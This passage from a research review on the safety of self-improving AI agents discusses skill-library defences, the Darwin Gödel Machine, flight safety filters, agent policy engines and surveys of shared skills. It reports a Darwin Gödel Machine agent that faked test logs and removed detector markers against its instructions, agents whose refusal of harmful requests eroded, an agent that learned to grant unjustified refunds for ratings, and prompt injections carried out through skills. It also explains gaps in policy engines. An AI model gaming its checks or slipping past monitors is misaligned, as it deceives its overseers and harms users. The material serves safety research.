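In the contract example, the critic should mark the step that sends a copy outside, and the deleter should cut it and leave the rest of the filing procedure. A reviewer can check such a repair easily because it only removes or narrows what was there. But it can't add a missing step, such as asking the contract's owner for permission.

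The critic also can't keep a skill out of the library. If the deleter fails, the agent's protection depends on ranking and retirement, and retirement for harmful use requires someone or something to recognize the harm. Retirement worked well in the experiment: the agent never again loaded any of the 169 skills that had reached two harmful uses. With retirement switched off, the agent loaded 144 of 150 such skills again. For a payment or a leaked password, though, even one harmful use may be too many.

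Mao and colleagues compared SafeEvolve with other defences on OpenClaw. The figures are averages for AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The "Usefulness only" control manages the library similarly to SafeEvolve but without information about safety. SecureClaw hardens the agent's setup with fixed rules, and ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate program that watches the agent.

| Defence | Unsafe skill loaded, new session | Harm, new session | Useful work completed, new session | Useful work completed, learning phase |
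|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% | 58.4% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% | 65.1% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% | 58.4% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% | 58.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% | 61.3% |

SafeEvolve cut new-session harm from 21.3% to 4.0% and barely changed usefulness during learning, but it lowered new-session usefulness by almost 13 percentage points. It is not clearly the best defence, because SecureClaw allowed almost as little harm and let the agent complete more tasks. Of the 150 new-session tasks, SafeEvolve allowed harm in six and SecureClaw in seven, while the agent completed 61 with SafeEvolve and 90 with SecureClaw. SafeEvolve's advantage is that the agent loaded far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter when a skill does harm that SecureClaw's rules do not cover.

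Retiring skills accounts for most of the lost usefulness. Without retirement, the agent completed 91 of the 150 tasks and caused harm in eight. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP is designed to avoid this loss. It replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair, and it quarantines doubtful skills so that they can be restored later. It recovered most of the usefulness but allowed harm in two more tasks than SafeEvolve did.

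The control that ignored safety eliminated new-session harm with EvoSkill, but with AutoSkill harm rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%. Removing useless skills can therefore remove harmful ones by accident, but not reliably. None of the defences did much against direct requests for harm, and the agent still carried out about two-thirds of the malicious tasks with each of them.

### Learning that goes wrong without an attacker

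*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that become less safe, mostly in cases where no adversary is involved. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. Before learning, it refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests. With the strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused only 54.4%.

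*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks, mainly because of experience that emphasized carrying tasks out. Adding examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused legitimate requests too. These experiments lasted up to 800 learning steps. *Practice Makes Unsafe* found little harm after harmless experience, but it measured something different. Mao and colleagues' control contained only harmless requests, so it could not show whether the agents had become more willing to carry out harmful ones.

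Safety can decline suddenly or gradually. Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until the test at round 60, when it was much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then started to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A model that trained itself on programming tasks it had invented became less safe gradually, over 200 steps, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful.

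Another test used 25 pairs of tasks and eight language models. Agents created software tools for the first task in each pair and could reuse them in the second, where security mattered. On average, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% the tool was vulnerable, and in 31.0% the agent used a sound tool unsafely. SkillCompiler's tests of single programs, described earlier, could miss such misuse. The result does not show that saving tools made the agents less safe, because models may write vulnerable code just as often when they start afresh.

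Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests instead of proofs

The agents described so far change what they know, but some agents also rewrite the software they run on. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite its software only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice and instead test each change on programming benchmarks.

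The system starts with one coding agent made up of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round it picks a parent agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well.

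The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The system can therefore build on changes that made an agent worse, which is a second difference from the Gödel machine. This helped in the main experiment, where the best agent's lineage included two drops in performance.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gain carried over to tasks not used for selection. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and the one developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. The language model stayed fixed, so all of these gains came from better tools and procedures.

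The same project produced clear examples of an agent gaming its tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by a company involved in the work, describes an agent that faked a log of passing software tests it had never run. The log entered the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the system itself to solve this problem. They inserted special markers wherever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. They scored new agents on how well they avoided this. One agent improved without gaming the test and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that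 such gaming was more frequent when they did not hide it.

The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every change. But the markers were in code that the agent could edit, so hiding the detector was not enough to protect the measurement. A shield avoids this problem as long as the learner cannot change the shield or its inputs. The Darwin Gödel Machine had some protection of this kind, since its agents all ran in isolated environments and could not alter the archive or the selection of parents.

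Some other systems have looser limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Such an agent may use a new tool before anyone can test it.

### Deciding which memories become skills

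An agent can also be more careful about what it turns into a skill in the first place. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, present MSCE, which requires evidence from several episodes. It first stores individual steps with their outcomes. When the same pattern has worked in enough separate episodes, a language model writes a general procedure, and the system estimates its gain:

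G = average value of steps that used the procedure − average value of other steps

The second average also includes a baseline, so that a few poor steps cannot make the procedure look good. MSCE turns the procedure into a skill only if G exceeds a threshold and recent evidence still fits the procedure without a major rewrite. Ordinary code then checks the draft. It must cite real evidence from the agent's history and use only tools that appear in that evidence. Once the skill is in use, MSCE estimates its reliability as

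η = (successes + 1)/(uses + 2)

A new skill starts with a reliability of 0.5. This rises to 0.9 after eight successes in eight uses, or to 0.75 after eight successes in ten. Skills with low reliability stay on probation or go into an archive.

These rules improved performance. On software engineering tasks, for example, the agent succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with 38.5% without memory or skills. Tang and colleagues evaluate only capability, so the effect on safety is uncertain. Waiting for evidence from several episodes should help against a single bad lesson, like the refund that misled the customer service agent. It would help less against an adversary who repeats the same harmful procedure, because the evidence would be real, the outcomes would count as successes and the procedure would be stable. The feedback can include information about safety, but someone has to supply that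 information.

If a company discovers that one user's requests were malicious, it could also use the links to evidence to find and review every skill that relies on those requests.

### What a saved skill allows that weights do not

An engineer can read a skill, compare it with the previous version, test it separately, restore the old version or delete it. Among the methods in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, AutoSkill saves a snapshot when it merges skills, and SkillsVote keeps a dated backup of each skill it edits. If learning has changed a network's weights instead, the engineer can restore an earlier copy, but that also removes everything useful the network has learned since. Further training may not undo the damage. When Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

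Each of these advantages has limits. Reading a skill helps only if the reader notices the problem. AutoSkill's unsafe skills averaged about 4 on a scale where 5 means that an unsafe step is fully disguised. Mao and colleagues define a 4 as looking legitimate to everyone except a reviewer focused on security. Reading can also fail because no single entry is at fault. The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests had saved strategies for ordinary software work, and a reviewer could easily have approved every one of them, but the network responded differently with all of them in its prompt.

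A better safeguard is to retest the whole agent after each update, on harmful requests as well as ordinary work. The tests have to be this frequent because a single bad lesson can change an agent's behaviour within a few tasks. If the agent fails, the engineer can restore the last skill library that passed.

Deleting a skill may not remove everything the agent learned from it. The learning method may have merged the harmful step into other skills, which is one reason to record each skill's lineage. In a system such as HASP, which also trains its network on runs that its programs have corrected, training may have built the harmful behavior into the weights. Restoring the library also doesn't recall emails that the agent has already sent.

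### Code or prose

The skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe* were mostly written instructions for a language model to follow, although EvoSkill can add scripts. MSCE's skills are also in natural language. The reusable tools that Shao, Ren and colleagues tested were code, and so were the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine. None of these studies compares the safety of code and natural-language skills on the same tasks, and their figures can't be compared with each other because they measure different kinds of harm.

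Skills stored as programs could be safer or less safe than skills stored as written instructions. The tools a program calls are explicit in its code, so a verifier like the one in Soteria could reject a contract skill that sends anything outside. The effect of written instructions depends on the network that reads them, but that network may also ignore a harmful instruction. According to the independent judge, Claude Code with AutoSkill loaded an unsafe skill in 49.3% of new-session tasks but caused harm in only 18.7%. When an unsafe skill was loaded without causing harm, the task may not have called for the harmful step, or the model may have skipped it. An interpreter would have carried out the step every time the program reached it.

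A fair experiment would give three agents the same experience, stored as prose in one, as programs in another and as changes to the weights in the third. It would measure harm on later tasks, how often reviewers found the harmful procedure, and how much harm and useful ability remained after they tried to remove it. It should also run each agent with and without a monitor on its tool calls, because a monitor can block the agent from sending out private files whether the call came from a program, stored prose or the weights.

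## What deployed systems and incidents show

Almost all the evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and benchmarks. Deployed systems also meet conditions that nobody planned, such as a gust of wind or several payments at once, so observing them can reveal failures that experiments miss. Observation is weaker evidence about causes and rates. Deployments usually have no control group, so an aircraft that lands safely with a safety layer might also have landed safely without one. Often nobody counts the uneventful runs either, so three accidents could mean a failure rate of 30% or of one in a million.

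### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The agents had trained in simulators and practised air combat against simulated opponents. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) puts the total at 21 flights by September 2023. By then the aircraft had also fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. An official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

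Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time. The aircraft also had what AFRL calls a safety trip system. AFRL does not describe its rules, but such systems generally take control from the main controller when the aircraft reaches a set limit.

The underlying pattern is the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller operates the system while a simple rule monitors the state. The rule switches to a trusted controller before the system reaches a state that the trusted controller can't recover from. Engineers have to verify only the rule and the trusted controller, so they can replace the untrusted one without a new proof. REVEL's combined policy is a version of this pattern with a neural network as the untrusted controller.

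The X-62A team relied heavily on this freedom to change the software. According to Kohler, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could update an agent from flight data and fly the new version within hours. According to Defense News, they sometimes uploaded software while the jet was in the air. This resembles continual learning, except that engineers made the updates.

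Few results have been published. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. But even 21 flights without an intervention would show, with 95% confidence, only that the intervention rate was below about 13% per flight. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not test one fixed controller. Neither AFRL nor Kohler says how often the trip system acted, and if it never did, the flights hardly tested it. Officials also declined to tell Defense News how often the AI had won.

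None of this amounted to certification. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Air Force's Test Pilot School, was concerned that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### A safety filter with a published proof

In September 2024, the X-62A flew with a safety layer whose mathematics is public. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe this layer, called Guardrails. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. From this simulation it calculates a margin h, the smallest distance to any safety limit during the turn. If the aircraft could not complete the turn within the simulated time, h is negative. Guardrails then blends two commands:

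u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) if h ≥ 0, and λ = 1 otherwise

The constant β sets how early the layer intervenes. If β is 1, the backup manoeuvre contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore loses control gradually, rather than all at once as with a Simplex switch. Singletary and colleagues prove that the margin never falls below zero if it starts at zero or above and the aircraft moves as their model describes.

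The layer completed 14 test points over five flights. In some, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The layer kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In another test, it had to keep the load factor, the force in g that the pilot feels, between 0.2 and 4. The load factor cannot overshoot in the model if the command stays within the limits, but on the real aircraft it exceeded them by fractions of a g. The proof was correct, but it relied on a slightly inaccurate model. The model also represents the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

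A human flew the aircraft in all of these tests, so they did not show that the filter can contain a learned controller. The evidence for that comes from a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and a related filter had to steer the X-62A away.

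*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would control one of two aircraft flying in formation. The plan allowed only daytime flights without adversaries, required every scenario to be simulated beforehand, and kept a safety pilot ready to take over. These restrictions bring the flight conditions closer to the proof's assumptions. None of these accounts reports a flight in which a formally proven filter supervised a learned controller.

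### A factory robot whose rules need expert approval

The simpler arrangement is to keep the safety layer fixed while the controller changes. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a November proposal from Bosch's AI research centre, would let a factory robot learn new rules as well. The robot's knowledge base holds safety rules and facts about parts, tools and procedures. A planner checks every proposed sequence of actions against this knowledge base.

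The paper's example is a robot that fastens a small screw into an aluminium part. A vision model identifies the screw and estimates with 0.70 confidence that its thread is M3. The thread and material of the hole come from the factory's design data. The planner checks that the screw fits the hole and looks up the maximum torque for that thread and material, which is 0.6 newton metres. The robot stops tightening if the torque rises too steeply, which suggests the screw has gone in crooked.

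After repeated failures of this kind, the learning component may propose lowering the limit to 0.55 newton metres. The new value enters the knowledge base only if an expert approves it. This rule is sensible because an expert can judge a change to one number much more easily than a change to a network's weights.

However, the approval covers only the explicit knowledge. The networks that recognize parts and move the arm also keep learning, and the proposal does not require an expert to approve their updates. In the example, the check that the screw fits the hole depends on the vision model, so retraining that model could cause a bad match without any change to the rules. The torque limit does not depend on the vision model and might catch the mistake, but only once the robot had started to drive the screw in.

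The proposal isn't based on experiments or field data, and its figures only illustrate the design. It also doesn't estimate how many changes experts would have to review, which could determine whether the rule works in a factory with hundreds of robots.

### Policy engines for commercial agents

Companies can already buy a runtime monitor for agents that call tools. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that its monitor had left preview on 3 March. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, where a policy engine accepts or rejects each one, rejecting any that no rule permits.

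The rules are written in Cedar, an access-control language. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that allows bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The engine will always reject a quantity of 40, but it will accept a quantity of 60 even if the model made it up.

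Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so an analysis tool can translate policies into formulas and prove things about them. It can find a policy that permits everything or nothing, find two policies that conflict, or compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the old policy never discounts limited-edition products, and the new one refuses them the discount only on orders of more than 200 items. The tool reports that the new policy permits more, such as a discount on an order for 73 items, even though the extra condition looks like a restriction. This comparison is useful for agents that gain new tools, because somebody will have to keep editing their policies.

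Like Soteria's proofs, these checks can miss a policy that is consistent but wrong, such as one with a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500. Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model write it in Cedar. AWS says the automated checks significantly improve the accuracy of this translation, but gives no figures.

Cedar cannot express the email assistant's rule about private records, because that rule depends on what the assistant did earlier. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension that can express such rules. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on the new rules. A company therefore cannot get automated proofs about a rule that covers a sequence of actions.

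Rules about sequences are also easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the engine allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. The engine would reject the third if the rule added up requested transfers instead.

The engine also has a limited memory. AWS's *Temporal policies* states that a rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, which the calling software identifies. The assistant that saves a summary of a private file on Monday and emails it on Tuesday could therefore get past the rule. Adding or changing a rule about sequences also ends all open sessions, and a new session starts with an empty history. If the assistant still has the private text in its context then, the engine has no record that the assistant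 read the file.

The engine checks only calls that go through the gateway. For scripts, AWS offers a separate program, described in *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*. It lets a script access the computer only through operations that a Cedar policy authorizes, so it could run skills that an agent has saved as code.

Almost everything known about these products comes from AWS, and InfoQ's article mostly summarizes the company's announcement. Nobody seems to have published independent data on how many harmful or harmless calls the engine blocks in practice, or how often customers' policies contain mistakes.

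### Surveys of publicly shared skills

Independent data exist on skills because many authors publish theirs for others to install. A published skill is a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in about three months. Almost 78% of the skills had no stars or comments from users.

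Three surveys tried to measure how many shared skills are dangerous. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used code analysis and a language model to scan skills from two marketplaces. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and checked whether skills that scanners had flagged fitted the software projects they came from. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched all of ClawHub for accidental flaws and had people review 3,428 flagged cases.

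| Survey | Skills collected or scanned | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Skills with at least one vulnerability, broadly defined | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Flagged skills that still looked suspicious in context | 15 of 2,887 skill-project pairs (0.52%) |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 | Skills in which input from the agent could run as a command | 315 (0.6%) |

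The results differ so much mainly because the surveys counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues included malicious code, careless code and patterns that could make harm easier, such as not pinning a software dependency to one version. They rated 5.2% of skills as high severity. Li and colleagues counted a skill only if a reviewer confirmed a path from the agent's input to a command, and they looked only in Python and JavaScript. Holzbauer and colleagues reported a percentage of flagged skills, not of all skills, and a careful attacker could build a project that makes a malicious skill look normal.

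Automatic scanners do not yet reliably identify the skills that deserve a review. The three marketplaces in the survey by Holzbauer and colleagues flagged 6.0%, 23.0% and 46.8% of their skills. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills they had all checked. In a small pool of cases that humans also judged, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved a review.

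Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on skills with known labels. The best scanner that a marketplace uses missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, it would catch about 95 and flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 20 would be correct. Human labels are also uncertain, since when they rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, they agreed on only 95.

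Most shared skills also contain no program that a verifier could check. Holzbauer and colleagues found executable code in 44.3% of the skills on ClawHub, but scripts in only 12% to 16% of the skills from their other sources. A skill can change after someone approves it. Holzbauer and colleagues identified seven abandoned GitHub projects that an attacker could have taken over, which would have affected 121 skills.

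Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent could trigger the flaws. They ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent that read content containing planted instructions. The agent carried out the planted command in 48.5% of cases, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In almost all the other successful attacks, the agent's own command line ran the command before the skill started. Repairing every skill would have prevented few of these attacks, because the command line was outside the part under review.

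The surveys cover published skills and do not track what happens after people install them. They therefore can't show how often skills cause harm in use, or whether skills that agents learn for themselves are more dangerous. The experiments by Mao and colleagues address the second question.

### What a limit on execution covers

Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills in an environment that is meant to be isolated. An engineer has left one internet connection open by mistake, and the agent uses it to reach another company's computers. The test software blocks messages between copies of the agent, but the copies can still leave notes for each other in a shared folder.

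For the agents described here, a limit on execution holds only for the channels it covers, and only if engineers have configured it as intended. In this hypothetical test, the block on messages does not cover the shared folder, and the connection is open because the limit on it was not configured as intended. The command line in Li and colleagues' tests is a real example of an uncovered channel.

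The evidence on commercial agents and shared skills does not show how well a formally verified shield would work, because none of it comes from tests of one. A shield's proof applies only if every action passes through the shield, which engineers have to check on the running system. For example, they could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before starting the agent, and again whenever the agent acquires a new tool.
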